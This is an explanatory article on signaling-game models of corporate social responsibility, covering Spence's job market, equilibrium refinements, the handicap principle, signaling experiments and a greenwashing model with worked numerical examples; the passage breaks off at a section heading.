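# Costly signaling models of corporate responsibility: when cosmetic and real investment look the same

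## What does it mean for cosmetic and real responsibility spending to pool?

Corporate social responsibility is what a company does for the social good beyond what the law and its own transactions require. Examples include cutting emissions below the legal limit, paying extra for materials from a mine without child labor, and giving money away. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, uses a similar definition, under which the actions need only "appear to further some social good". That wording covers both real and cosmetic spending. Real investment produces the good the company claims, while a cosmetic measure is a cheap symbolic act that looks like real investment to an observer who does not check. Economists say that companies pool when those that care about the social good and those that don't make the same visible gesture, so that outsiders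 can't use it to tell them apart.

### A quality that buyers never get to see

Buyers can eventually judge most products for themselves. Economists call clothes a search good because buyers can inspect them before paying, and wine an experience good because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter recount in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers cannot judge a credence attribute even after using the product. A coffee grower's earnings are one example, because they don't change how the coffee tastes. Feddersen and Gilligan (2001), in *Saints and Markets*, modeled markets for goods of this kind, with activists supplying the information that buyers cannot gather.

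Responsibility is a difficult case even among credence attributes because its benefits are intangible and fall on the public at large, as Mahenc and Volle (2019) point out in *Watching the Watchers*. Labels and certificates are supposed to give buyers the information they lack, but they can fail. Mahenc and Volle cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 and warnings about illegal logging by companies that carried the Forest Stewardship Council's label. Repeat business doesn't help much either. Customers notice when a winemaker cuts corners and buy elsewhere the next year, but a coffee company may lose no customers if it quietly stops paying its growers the promised premium.

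Companies still have good reasons to want the reputation. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, list three. Customers may take responsibility as a sign that the product is good. They may like having the company give to good causes on their behalf. Or there may be a halo effect, where a good opinion of the company on one matter influences people's judgment of it on others. Godfrey's survey of earlier research adds committed employees, general trust, and regulators who leave the company alone.

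Companies also hope that a good reputation will limit the damage when something goes wrong. Godfrey argues that "good deeds earn chits", meaning that past generosity builds moral capital that works somewhat like insurance. In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan (2011) propose that after an accident, investors and regulators have to judge how far bad luck or bad management was to blame, and a responsible record tips them toward luck. Minor and Morgan looked at 184 product recalls by large American companies between 1991 and 2006. Companies with a rating for doing good and none for doing harm gained 1.1% in market value around the recall. Those with neither rating lost 0.5%, those with only a harm rating lost 0.9%, and those with both lost 2.5%. The best and worst groups contained just 19 and 27 recalls, with widely scattered returns, so the ordering is only suggestive. Prosecutors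 also seem to be more lenient with responsible companies. In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) estimated that such companies received sanctions $14.3 million, or 65%, lower in American foreign-bribery cases. Hong and Liskovich had earlier estimated the difference at $2 million, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. Brammer and Pavelin, in *Corporate reputation and an insurance motivation for corporate social investment*, suggest that this insurance could push companies toward more irresponsible conduct, and *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (2024) includes the prediction that it may not protect companies when the failure is itself social or environmental.

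### Spence's job market

Companies are rewarded for seeming responsible, and outsiders mostly can't check whether they are. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyzed this kind of problem in hiring. An employer cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1, and the employer pays each applicant what he expects that applicant to produce. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, but y units of it cost a less able worker y, in money and effort, and an able worker only y/2.

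Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Then nobody has a reason to acquire any amount except zero or exactly y\*. A less able worker acquires none if 1 > 2 − y\*. An able worker acquires y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y\* lies between 1 and 2. The employer's rule is then right for every worker he hires, and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

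This is a signaling game, in which an informed party acts and an uninformed observer uses the action to infer a hidden fact, then responds. Economists call the hidden fact the informed party's type. In Spence's market, the type is ability. Here, a company is either responsible, meaning it values the social good as well as profit, or profit-driven, meaning it values only profit. The observer can be a customer, a job applicant, an investor or a regulator, and starts with a prior probability φ that the company is responsible. The company then does something visible, the observer revises that probability, and the company receives a reward that depends on the revised probability. The full reputation reward, R, is what a company gains when observers take it to be responsible instead of profit-driven.

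Spence's model doesn't fit companies perfectly. He deliberately wrote about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, whereas companies return every year. But returning gives a company a reason to signal honestly only if the public eventually learns the truth, and a credence attribute prevents that. So a one-round game is a reasonable place to start.

In an equilibrium of such a game, each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the observer's beliefs match how the types behave. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) gives the standard classification. In a separating equilibrium, the two types act differently, so the action reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same signal and the observer learns nothing from it, so the probability stays at φ. In a hybrid equilibrium, at least one type randomizes. For example,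 if every responsible company runs a program and some profit-driven ones copy it, an observer who sees a program should raise the estimate that the company is responsible but can't be sure.

Separation depends on a cost difference. Spence called it his critical assumption that signaling costs less for the more able, because otherwise everyone would respond to the same wages in the same way. Later writers call the general version the single-crossing condition, because on a graph, the two types' curves of equally good combinations of signal and reward cross only once. For companies, it requires that increasing the signal costs the responsible type less, net of benefits, than it costs the imitator. Kreps and Sobel show that when the condition holds, the better type never sends less of the signal than the worse type. The two may still send the same amount, so the condition doesn't rule out pooling.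 It also doesn't guarantee that separation is possible. In Spence's example, education comes only in lumps of one unit or three. One unit is too little to set the able apart, and three cost them more than the higher wage is worth.

### Too many equilibria

Spence noticed that his market has infinitely many equilibria. Any y\* between 1 and 2 will separate the workers, and the higher values just take more effort for the same information. Some equilibria separate nobody. Suppose three-quarters of the workers are able, so an employer who knows nothing about an applicant pays the average, 1.75. If he pays that to everyone below the cutoff for a wage of 2, and the cutoff is above half a unit, the extra 0.25 isn't worth the effort even to the able workers, and everyone stays at zero. In another equilibrium, everyone earns 1.75 but still acquires 0.6 units, because the employer would assume that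 anyone without them is less able and pay only 1. Spence concluded that jobs can have stable entry requirements that convey no information. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, attributes the waste in an equilibrium like this one purely to unfortunate expectations.

The problem arises with signals that nobody sends. An employer learns from experience what a given amount of education indicates about a worker, but if no worker ever has that amount, he can believe anything about it without being proved wrong. Kreps and Sobel describe equilibria that survive because the observer "threatens with beliefs", assuming the worst of anyone who departs from the usual pattern.

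Game theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by asking which of these beliefs are sensible. The best-known rule is the intuitive criterion, from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). In the market where everyone stays at zero and earns 1.75, suppose an applicant has 0.4 units of education. A less able worker could not gain by this even if the employer believed he was able, since 2 − 0.4 is only 1.6. An able worker could, since 2 − 0.2 is 1.8. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is able, and able workers should anticipate this and get the education, which breaks the pooling equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every separating equilibrium that demands more education than necessary. Only the separating equilibrium with the least education remains, with y\* at 1.

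Joseph Stiglitz raised a good objection to this. The argument compares 1.6 with 1.75, but the less able can't go on earning 1.75 once the able have left the pool. When the able signal, anyone without education earns 1, so 1.6 becomes attractive to the less able too, and 0.4 units of education no longer identifies the able. To set themselves apart, the able need one full unit, which leaves them with 1.5, less than the 1.75 they started with. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) shows how strange the result can get. If only one worker in a hundred is less able, the pool pays everyone 1.99, yet under the intuitive criterion the able still pay for education and end up with 1.5. Cho and Kreps admitted that their criterion "is not completely intuitive".

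Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proposed a different rule, undefeated equilibrium, in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). It compares whole equilibria. Roughly, it rejects an equilibrium if a signal that nobody sends in it is sent in another equilibrium, the types who send that signal are better off in the other equilibrium, and the observer's beliefs in the first don't account for this. In *Reconsidering Spence* (2014), Perri applies the rule to the case above, where three-quarters of workers are able, and finds that the pool survives because able workers get 1.75 by pooling and 1.5 by separating. If half of workers are able, the able get 1.5 either way, and if fewer are, the able do better by separating. The prior share of good types therefore matters under this rule, because each good type gains less from proving it is good as that share rises.

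The undefeated rule often leaves several possible equilibria, as Zeng notes. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, compared it with the intuitive criterion in an experiment on a firm that knows more than an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted people's choices poorly, and the undefeated rule did better. This is only one experiment in one setting, but it is a reason not to dismiss pooling as purely theoretical.

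### A company with a cheap way out

The company can now choose between a real responsibility program and a cosmetic one. The reputation reward R is 100. A real program costs 100. A responsible company values the good it does at 40, so its net cost, C, is 60, while a profit-driven company bears the full 100. A cosmetic program costs either company k = 5 and does no good.

| Choice | Net cost to a responsible company | Net cost to a profit-driven company |
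|---|---|---|
| Real program | 60 | 100 |
| Cosmetic version | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If observers can tell a real program from a cosmetic one, the two types of company can separate. The responsible company funds the real program, collects 100 and comes out 40 ahead. The profit-driven company would only break even by funding it, and in this example it does nothing when the payoffs tie. It would lose 5 on a cosmetic program, because everyone would see through it.

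Suppose instead that observers can't tell real and cosmetic programs apart. They see only that a company has a program, and they assign probability μ to that company being responsible. The reward is proportional to μ, so a company with a program collects 100μ whichever version it chose. The responsible company nets 100μ − 60 from the real program and 100μ − 5 from the cosmetic one. Whatever μ is, the cosmetic version is better by 55 for the responsible company and by 95 for the profit-driven one, so neither funds the real program.

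The responsible company still values the good at 40, but the real version costs 95 more than the imitation. Reputation used to cover the remaining 55. Now the company can get the same reputation from the imitation, which costs 5, so it no longer has enough reason to pay for the real version.

Cosmetic spending can't separate the types either, because it costs both the same and so single-crossing fails. If only responsible companies used it, a profit-driven one could copy them and earn 95. Both types therefore use it, and the observer learns nothing beyond the prior. With φ at one half, each company earns 45. The responsible company earned only 40 when observers could tell the types apart, so at this prior it has no selfish reason to want better-informed observers. It would have one if φ were below 0.45. At 0.2, for instance, it earns only 15 from pooling.

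In another pool, neither company does anything and observers don't think worse of them for it. With φ at one half, each company gets 50, which is more than in the pool where both make the gesture. The undefeated rule selects the pool without the gesture, while the intuitive criterion doesn't settle between them. Companies keep paying 5 for the gesture only if observers take its absence as a bad sign. The gesture is then much like Spence's job requirement that conveys no information. No one funds the real program in either pool.

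Mahenc and Volle get a similar result from a richer model, in which two firms decide whether to invest in social goodwill and then set prices, and buyers use the prices to infer whether the firms invested. When prices alone cannot credibly signal investment, the firms drop their pledges. Adding an independent auditor, even one who makes mistakes, makes possible equilibria in which a firm invests and buyers can tell from its price that it did.

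## How much must a signal cost to keep imitators out?

The responsible company stopped funding its real program because an imitation costing 5 earned the same reputation. Now suppose nobody can fake the program, for example because an auditor traces the money to the coffee growers and every observer knows how much a company paid them. A profit-driven company can still copy the signal by paying the growers too, and it will whenever the reputation is worth more than the payment, so whether the signal works depends on the size of the payment.

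### The range that separates

Let s be the amount a company spends. As before, each unit costs the profit-driven company 1 and the responsible company, which values the good at 0.4, a net 0.6. Observers expect a certain amount. They take a company that spends it to be responsible and a company that spends less to be profit-driven. The reputation reward R is still 100. Two conditions then have to hold, which Rasmusen calls self-selection constraints:

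- The profit-driven company must not gain by copying. It would get 100 − s, against 0 for doing nothing, so s has to be at least 100.
- The responsible company must still gain by spending. It gets 100 − 0.6s, so s can be at most about 167.

Any amount between 100 and 167 separates the responsible company from the imitator. In general, the lower limit is R divided by the imitator's net cost per unit, and the upper limit is R divided by the responsible company's. Perri (2011), in *Spence Revisited*, derived a range of the same form for the job market. The top of that range is g times the bottom, where g is the less able worker's cost of education divided by the more able worker's. For the two companies, g is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the responsible company valued the good at 0.1 per unit, the range would narrow to between 100 and 111.

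Economists call the cheapest separation the Riley outcome, after John Riley. It leaves the responsible company with the same 40 as before. If observers expect it to spend 130, it keeps 22, and if they expect 167, it keeps nothing. Perri recounts Riley's argument that buyers who experiment will bring the requirement down to the minimum. This argument is less convincing for companies than for job applicants, because the people who judge a company often want the good its spending does. A campaign group, for example, has no reason to settle for 100 if the company would pay 150.

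The responsible company may prefer not to separate. If neither type spends anything, each receives 100φ, which exceeds the responsible company's payoff of 40 from separating when φ is above 0.4. (The threshold was 0.45 for the pool in which both types paid 5 for the gesture.) Under the undefeated rule, the responsible company therefore separates when φ is below 0.4 and spends nothing when φ is above it. At a prior of 0.8, separating would mean bearing a net cost of 60 to raise its reward from 80 to 100. Responsible companies thus have the least reason to prove themselves in industries that are already trusted. The profit-driven company prefers the pool at any prior, since separation leaves it with nothing.

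The threshold of 0.4 is 1 − 0.6/1, where 0.6 and 1 are the two net costs, so it doesn't depend on the size of the reward. The same formula gives a threshold of one half in Spence's market, where education costs the less able twice as much as the able. In Perri's figures, education costs the less able only 1.5 times as much, and the able prefer to pool once they make up about a third of the workers.

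The responsible company's best choice may not be best for everyone else. Perri's market has two kinds of job, and signaling is useful because it gets workers into the right one. In one of his examples, signaling raises total wealth as long as fewer than 40% of workers are able. Between 40% and 62.5%, able workers keep signaling even though it costs more than the better placement is worth. Above 62.5% they stop, and total wealth is higher as a result. Responsibility spending differs from education in this model because it does some good directly. When the responsible company decides to pool, the growers lose a payment of 100, which the company counts as a loss of only 40.

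The amount needed also grows in proportion to the reward. If R doubles to 200 because customers start to care more, the range becomes 200 to 333. A program of 100 no longer separates the types, because a profit-driven company now gains 100 by copying it. In an example from Rasmusen, a larger reward leaves no amount that separates the types. Workers can get only one unit of education, which costs a less able worker 4. When able workers produce 5.5 and less able ones 2, education raises the wage by 3.5, so the less able don't get it. When able workers produce 12, education would raise the wage by 10, so the less able want it too, and able workers can't get a second unit to distinguish themselves. A certificate with only one level has the same problem.

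### The handicap principle

At the smallest separating amount, the responsible company bears a net cost of 60. One might conclude that the signal is believable because it hurts the sender, and that honest signals have to be expensive. The best-known version of this idea is Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, from biology. In 1975, Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden that only a strong bird can survive. He later argued that signals have to be wasteful, since waste proves that an animal has something to spare.

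According to Penn and Számadó's *The Handicap Principle* (2019), the proposal did not work in three early models, and Richard Dawkins objected that by its logic evolution should favor males with one leg and one eye. In 1977, Zahavi also suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, because the same display costs a weak male more than a strong one. This difference in cost is nearly the same as Spence's condition for education.

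Most biologists accepted the principle after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave it a mathematical model. A male has a quality q that females can't see. He chooses a level of advertising a, from which females infer a perceived quality p. His fitness w falls with a and rises with p. Let w₁ be the change in fitness from slightly more advertising, and w₂ the change from slightly higher perceived quality. Grafen's main condition is that w₁/w₂ increases with q. Since w₁ is negative, this means that a better male gives up less fitness for each unit he gains. The two companies have the same w₂, but w₁ is −1 for the profit-driven one and −0.6 for the responsible one, so Grafen's condition is the single-crossing condition in different notation.

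Grafen proved that a stable outcome exists in which females judge quality correctly. He also argued that in any such outcome, signals are honest, costly, and costlier for lower-quality males, and concluded that a trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

His model also shows why a model with only two types may understate how much signaling it takes to separate them. Quality varies continuously among his males, so each has to advertise enough to discourage the male just below him from imitating him, and these steps add up. In Grafen's worked example, the advertising of the best males grows without limit as the quality of the worst approaches zero. The effect is milder for the companies in the running example. If there are companies of every degree of sincerity between the two, and the reward rises evenly with sincerity, each has to discourage the company just below it, which cares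 almost as much as it does. The most responsible company then spends about 128 instead of 100.

Penn and Számadó accept the model but reject Grafen's reading of it. His equations restrict the marginal cost, meaning the cost of advertising a little more, but don't determine an honest male's total cost. Grafen got a positive total by separately assuming that the worst males bear no cost, so any male who advertises more must bear some. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom had already constructed honest outcomes with cost-free signals, both for Grafen's game and for a well-known model of chicks begging their parents for food.

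Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general proof. In their setting, a signaler of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, and the receiver would ideally give ẑ. The signaler gets a benefit B(z) and would like more than ẑ. To keep it honest, some trade-off T, added to B, has to make ẑ the signaler's own best choice. Near that point, T takes the form

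T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more. The third, with ε above zero, makes ẑ the signaler's best choice among nearby signals rather than its worst. When the signaler is honest, z equals ẑ and only D(q) remains, so D(q) is the net cost or benefit of honesty. The conditions for a stable honest outcome don't restrict D(q), so an honest signaler can bear a net cost, break even or profit. When costs and benefits multiply rather than add, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or profitable. The proof covers only whether an honest outcome would last, and signalers may never reach one.

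### Why waste is a poor signal for a company

In the running example, if companies could only burn money, each unit would cost both types 1. The lower and upper limits on spending would both be 100, so the responsible company would gain nothing by separating. There is a range between the limits only because the responsible company values what the money buys. If it valued the good at the full cost, its net cost would be zero and it would keep the entire reward of 100, while a profit-driven company would still lose by copying any amount above 100. Rasmusen allows for separation where the signal costs the better type nothing or even benefits it, but he calls it nonstrategic because the better type would have done the same thing anyway.

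Burning money can keep imitators out if the responsible company has more to gain from the reputation. Penn and Számadó point out that differences in benefits can keep signals honest just as differences in costs can. Suppose customers eventually identify some imitators, so that the reputation is worth 100 to a responsible company but only 60 to a profit-driven one. The responsible company could then set itself apart by burning any amount between 60 and 100. With a credence attribute, though, customers may never identify the imitators, and the two rewards stay close together.

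In each of these cases, the cost of cheating relative to the gain deters imitators. An honest company might pay very little to signal. A coffee company that already pays its growers the promised premium can publish its payment records for almost nothing, whereas a company that doesn't would have to start paying the premium before it had such records to publish. A simulation of microbes in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* has the same structure. Cooperating cells give off a baseline signal at no cost, while liars incur a cost to produce it and almost never become established.

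Grafen's later work allows for low-cost signals. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) covers traits that already increased with quality before animals used them as signals. If the link to quality is strong, faking the trait can be prohibitively costly, and high-quality individuals don't need to exaggerate it, according to a University of Oxford summary, *Why do some organisms have such bizarre and extravagant traits*. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026) describes a general shift in the theory's focus from the costs honest signalers bear to the incentives they face.

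*Maynard Smith revisited* still takes the older view, treating the handicap principle as established. It cites an experiment in which blue jays signaled honestly when signals were costly but not when they cost little. But raising the cost of a signal usually raises the cost of a false one too, so this result fits both accounts. Measuring the cost of honest signals doesn't settle the matter either. If the cost rises steeply at the point where a signal becomes dishonest, as *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* notes, researchers may see no cost unless they first make chicks beg more than their hunger warrants.

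### A test with students

An experiment can vary the two costs separately. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) did this with 196 students in Budapest in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the students switched roles from round to round. In each round, a sender with a hidden type, high or low, chose one of two abstract symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a prize. The prize was worth 1,200 Hungarian forints to a sender of either type. The receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high type or refusing it to a low type.

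The researchers ran nine versions. In some, the "high" symbol cost a high-type sender 100 forints, and in others it was free or paid the sender 100. They also varied how much more the high symbol cost than the other symbol. The extra cost was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 1,500 for low types and 200 for high types. Signaling theory predicts honesty only when the extra costs are unequal, because a low type would then pay 1,500 to win 1,200, while a high type would pay 200.

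| Extra cost of the high symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 for both types | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| 1,500 for low types, 200 for high types | 71.0% | 58.1% |

The price honest senders paid made little difference to how often signals were honest. Signals were honest 59.4% of the time when the high symbol paid the high type, 57.0% when it was free and 60.3% when it cost something. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and honesty did not rise steadily with cost as the handicap principle suggests it should. Signals were most honest when the two types faced unequal extra costs and the high symbol paid the high type. The price to honest senders varied by only 200 forints in total, while the extra costs of the two types differed by 1,300, so a much higher price might have had a visible effect. Still, the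 results are good evidence that an honest signal doesn't have to cost the honest sender anything.

The students never separated completely. By the last rounds with unequal costs, more than 90% of low types avoided the high symbol, but only about 65% of high types used it. The receivers' behavior may explain the gap, because they gave the prize to 80% of senders who used the high symbol but also to 36% of those who didn't. Using it therefore raised a sender's expected winnings by about 530 forints, less than half the prize. After the extra cost, a high type gained only about 330 on average, while a low type lost about 970. Similarly, observers who also reward companies that don't signal reduce the gain from signaling, which discourages responsible companies as well as imitators.

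Some students also sent honest signals at a loss. When the high symbol cost both types an extra 1,500, nobody could profit from using it, yet high types still used it more often than low types. Számadó and colleagues suggest that switching roles gave everyone a reason to want honest signals, or that some people prefer to tell the truth. Either could make people in a laboratory more honest than companies in a market.

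Signals outside the laboratory can be much less informative. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido found that young starlings' begging posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food. Begging mainly distinguished very hungry chicks from well-fed ones.

### What a company's budget reveals

A large budget doesn't show that a company is sincere if an insincere company would also come out ahead by spending it. Suppose a company spends 150 on efficient machinery and gets half of it back through lower energy bills. The 150 is well above the threshold of 100, but a profit-driven company would bear a net cost of only 75 and come out 25 ahead. With half the money coming back, the program would have to cost 200 to deter that company. If all the money came back, no budget would be large enough to deter it.

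Spending that pays for part of itself can still be a good signal. In this example, the responsible company's net cost falls from 0.6 per unit to 0.1, so after spending 200 it keeps 80 of the reward, up from 40. It needs a larger budget to separate itself from imitators, but its total net cost is lower. The table shows how the range changes with the circumstances, assuming that a responsible company values the good at 0.4 per unit.

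| Circumstances | Reward | Net cost per unit, profit-driven | Net cost per unit, responsible | Spending that separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 100 to 167 |
| Half the money comes back | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 to 1,000 |
| Large company with ten times the reward | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 1,000 to 1,667 |
| Company short of cash | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 50 to 62.5 |

Rich companies are hard to judge by their spending. A large company usually has more customers and investors to impress, so its reputation is worth more. If the reward is 1,000, a profit-driven company will spend 900 to get it. A program of 100 that would be convincing from a small company is therefore no evidence of sincerity from a large one. A company short of cash, by contrast, gives up 2 of profit elsewhere for each unit it spends, so a program of 50 costs it 100, which is enough to deter an imitator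 in the same position.

Comparing a rich company's spending with a poor one's can mislead observers. Suppose a rich profit-driven company and a poor responsible one both stand to gain 100 from a signal. The signal must require spending at least 100 to deter the rich company, but that would cost the poor one at least 160. No amount would deter the rich company and still be worthwhile for the poor one, because the imitator now has the lower costs. At 80, the rich company would come out ahead and the poor one would lose, so observers who trusted the bigger spender would pick the profit-driven company.

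Spending can show who has money. Zahavi made this point about waste, and Penn and Számadó trace it to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought the rich display useless luxuries because only they can afford to. Neither argument gives an observer reason to think a big spender is also responsible.

An observer learns more by comparing a company's spending with what the company stands to gain from its reputation. Outsiders rarely know how much that is. If the gain grows with sales, they can use spending as a share of revenue as a rough substitute, but even that can mislead if a company spends only where outsiders are looking.

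## When do profit-driven firms copy visible responsibility spending?

A coffee company can publish what it pays its growers, but its customers will probably never learn how its mills dispose of their wastewater. A company that wants a good name at low cost can therefore pay the growers well and neglect the wastewater. Wu, Zhang and Xie (2020), in *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing*, modeled this possibility as a signaling game. Their profit-driven company really spends money on the activities that outsiders observe and misleads people only about the rest.

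### The model

Suppose a company has many responsibility activities of equal size, and outsiders can observe a share α of them. The company invests x in each visible activity and y in each hidden one. An investment of z in an activity produces z units of social good and costs c(z). The example below uses c(z) = z²/2, so each unit costs more than the last.

Buyers will pay R more for a product if they know that a responsible company made it. They see x but not y, work out a probability μ that the company is responsible, and pay a premium of μR. The profit-driven company wants to maximize

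μR − αc(x) − (1 − α)c(y).

The responsible company also values the good it does, with a weight of γ on each unit, so it maximizes

μR + γ[αx + (1 − α)y] − αc(x) − (1 − α)c(y).

Let γ be 0.8, R be 0.16 and the prior φ be 0.8, so four companies in five are responsible. (The units are arbitrary, and these numbers are much smaller than the 100 of the earlier examples only because the costs are.)

Buyers can't see y, the investment in hidden activities, so it can't affect the premium, and each company invests as it would if nobody were watching. The profit-driven company invests nothing. The responsible company invests until the next unit costs as much as the company values the good it does, which happens at z = γ = 0.8. That costs 0.32 per activity and produces good that the company values at 0.64. With full information, the responsible company would also invest 0.8 in each visible activity,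 and the profit-driven company would invest nothing in either kind.

The responsible company keeps doing some good here whatever buyers believe, because it can choose any amount and the first units cost almost nothing. In the earlier example, a cheap cosmetic program led it to abandon the real one, which was all or nothing and cost more than the company thought it was worth.

### From imitation to separation

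A profit-driven company can look responsible by copying only the visible part of a responsible company's spending. If the responsible company invests its usual 0.8, its program costs 0.32. Copying it costs 0.32α, where α is the visible share, because the imitator skips everything hidden. When α is 0.1, the imitation costs 0.032.

The profit-driven company gains at most 0.16 from copying, so copying stops being worthwhile once its cost, 0.32α, reaches 0.16, at α = 0.5. If outsiders can see at least half of the activities, both companies therefore behave as they would if everyone knew their types. Wu and colleagues call this cheap signaling, because the responsible company proves itself by doing what it wanted to do anyway. In the paper's general formula, this upper threshold for α is R/c(z), where z is the amount the responsible company would choose under full information.

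When α is below one half, investing 0.8 in each visible activity no longer deters imitators. The responsible company can still set itself apart by raising that investment until αc(x) = R, the incentive constraint from the last section. Its total spending on visible activities then equals R, or 0.16, and is concentrated in fewer activities as α falls. Solving for x gives √(2R/α), or √(0.32/α) here. At α = 0.25, the company invests about 1.13 in each visible activity instead of 0.8. The last unit costs it 1.13, but it values the good from that unit at only 0.8.

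Eventually the responsible company would rather tolerate imitators. If both types invest 0.8 in the visible activities, buyers learn nothing and pay everyone φR, or 0.128. The responsible company then gets 0.128 plus 0.32α, its net value from the visible work. If it separates, the premium of 0.16 exactly covers the cost of its visible work, which leaves it with the value it places on the good, γαx. It is indifferent between the two when

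γα√(2R/α) = φR + α(γz − c(z)).

Substituting the numbers gives 0.8√(0.32α) = 0.128 + 0.32α, and the solution is α ≈ 0.153. At α = 0.25, the responsible company gets 0.226 from its visible activities and the premium by separating, against 0.208 by pooling, so it separates. At α = 0.1, it would get 0.143 by separating and 0.160 by pooling, so it pools. The profit-driven company also gains from pooling, since it collects 0.128 and spends 0.032.

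The same condition appears in Wu and colleagues' online appendix, in the version of the model where buyers can bargain over the price, when their bargaining power is set to zero. With the cost function used here, the lower threshold equals the upper one multiplied by (1 − √(1 − φ))². Pooling ends at a visible share of about 0.04 if half of companies are responsible, and at 0.30 if 95% are. So pooling is again more likely where people already trust the industry.

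Both thresholds also rise in proportion to the reward. In the earlier model, which had a constant cost per unit, the reward did not affect whether the responsible company preferred to separate. It does here because costs rise steeply, so each extra dollar the company spends to outdo a tempted imitator does less good. If R is above 0.32, the responsible company has to over-invest even when outsiders can see everything. If R is above about 1.05, it gives up on separating at any level of transparency.

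These results depend on the undefeated rule, because the intuitive criterion would eliminate the pooling equilibrium at every α. The undefeated rule's prediction seems much more plausible here, since separating at α = 0.01 would require the responsible company to invest about 5.7 in each visible activity, seven times the usual amount, and would reduce its payoff from 0.131 to 0.045. Wu and colleagues also considered hybrid equilibria and found that the responsible company always does better in the equilibrium their rule selects.

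### How transparency can lower welfare

An outcome's value to society is the amount of good produced, with each unit worth 1, minus the cost of producing it. An activity is therefore worth z − z²/2, which is highest at z = 1. The responsible company's usual level of 0.8 is somewhat too low because the company values each unit of good at less than 1. The table gives averages per company when four in five companies are responsible.

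| Visible share | Visible investment, responsible | Visible investment, profit-driven | Good produced | Cost | Good minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none visible | none visible | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.384 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.656 | 0.262 | 0.394 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.664 | 0.266 | 0.398 |
| 0.16 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.719 | 0.343 | 0.376 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.706 | 0.320 | 0.386 |
| 0.35 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.294 | 0.389 |
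| 0.50 or more | 0.80 | 0 | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.384 |

In this example, welfare first rises with α, the share of companies' activity that outsiders can see, because the profit-driven company has to copy a larger visible program. Welfare drops when α passes 0.153, partly recovers, and then declines slightly as the over-investment fades. It is highest when outsiders see about 15% of what companies do, and it is no higher when they see everything than when they see nothing.

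Welfare falls at the threshold because the profit-driven company stops doing the visible work and the responsible company increases its own from 0.8 to about 1.45, well past the point where another unit is worth its cost. But the amount of good produced rises from 0.664 to about 0.719, so the fall in welfare comes entirely from the higher cost. A campaign group that cares only about the growers would prefer separation here, as would an economist who valued each unit of good at more than about 1.45.

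The welfare loss isn't inevitable either. Wu and colleagues say only that greater transparency can cause one. If γ were 0.5, the responsible company would normally invest 0.5, which is far too little. Crossing the threshold would raise its investment to about 0.90, and welfare would rise even though the imitator had dropped out. If four in five companies are responsible, welfare falls at the threshold only when γ is above about 0.55. The threat of imitation can therefore be useful when responsible companies are only weakly committed, because it makes them invest more than they otherwise would.

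Growers benefit from good pay even when a profit-driven company offers it to impress customers. Wu and colleagues conclude that greenwashing of this kind raises overall responsibility spending, compared with a world in which everyone knows which companies are profit-driven. The increase in the example is small. At α = 0.15, imitation adds 0.024 to the 0.64 units of good that companies would have produced anyway, or just under 4%, because only one company in five is an imitator and imitators copy only 15% of the work.

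Imitation does much more good when the reward is large and most activities are visible. Suppose R is 1.1 and outsiders can see everything. The types still pool, so the profit-driven company does as much good as the responsible one, and average output rises from 0.64 to 0.80. Buyers still can't tell which companies are responsible, but in this case the companies' motives make no difference to the growers. If outsiders can see little, or the visible gesture does no good in itself, this argument for pooling mostly disappears.

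Buyers also have a reason to dislike pooling, because they all pay a premium of 0.128 whichever company they buy from. Those who buy from the profit-driven company would have paid no premium had they known its type, while those who buy from the responsible one would have been willing to pay 0.16. These gains and losses cancel out on average, so the welfare table omits them. They no longer cancel if some buyers would have refused to buy from a profit-driven company at all, because pooling then leads them to buy things they don't want. Separating the types prevents that loss. Wu and colleagues count these uninformed purchases as the harmful side of greenwashing.

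### When buyers pay for what a company does

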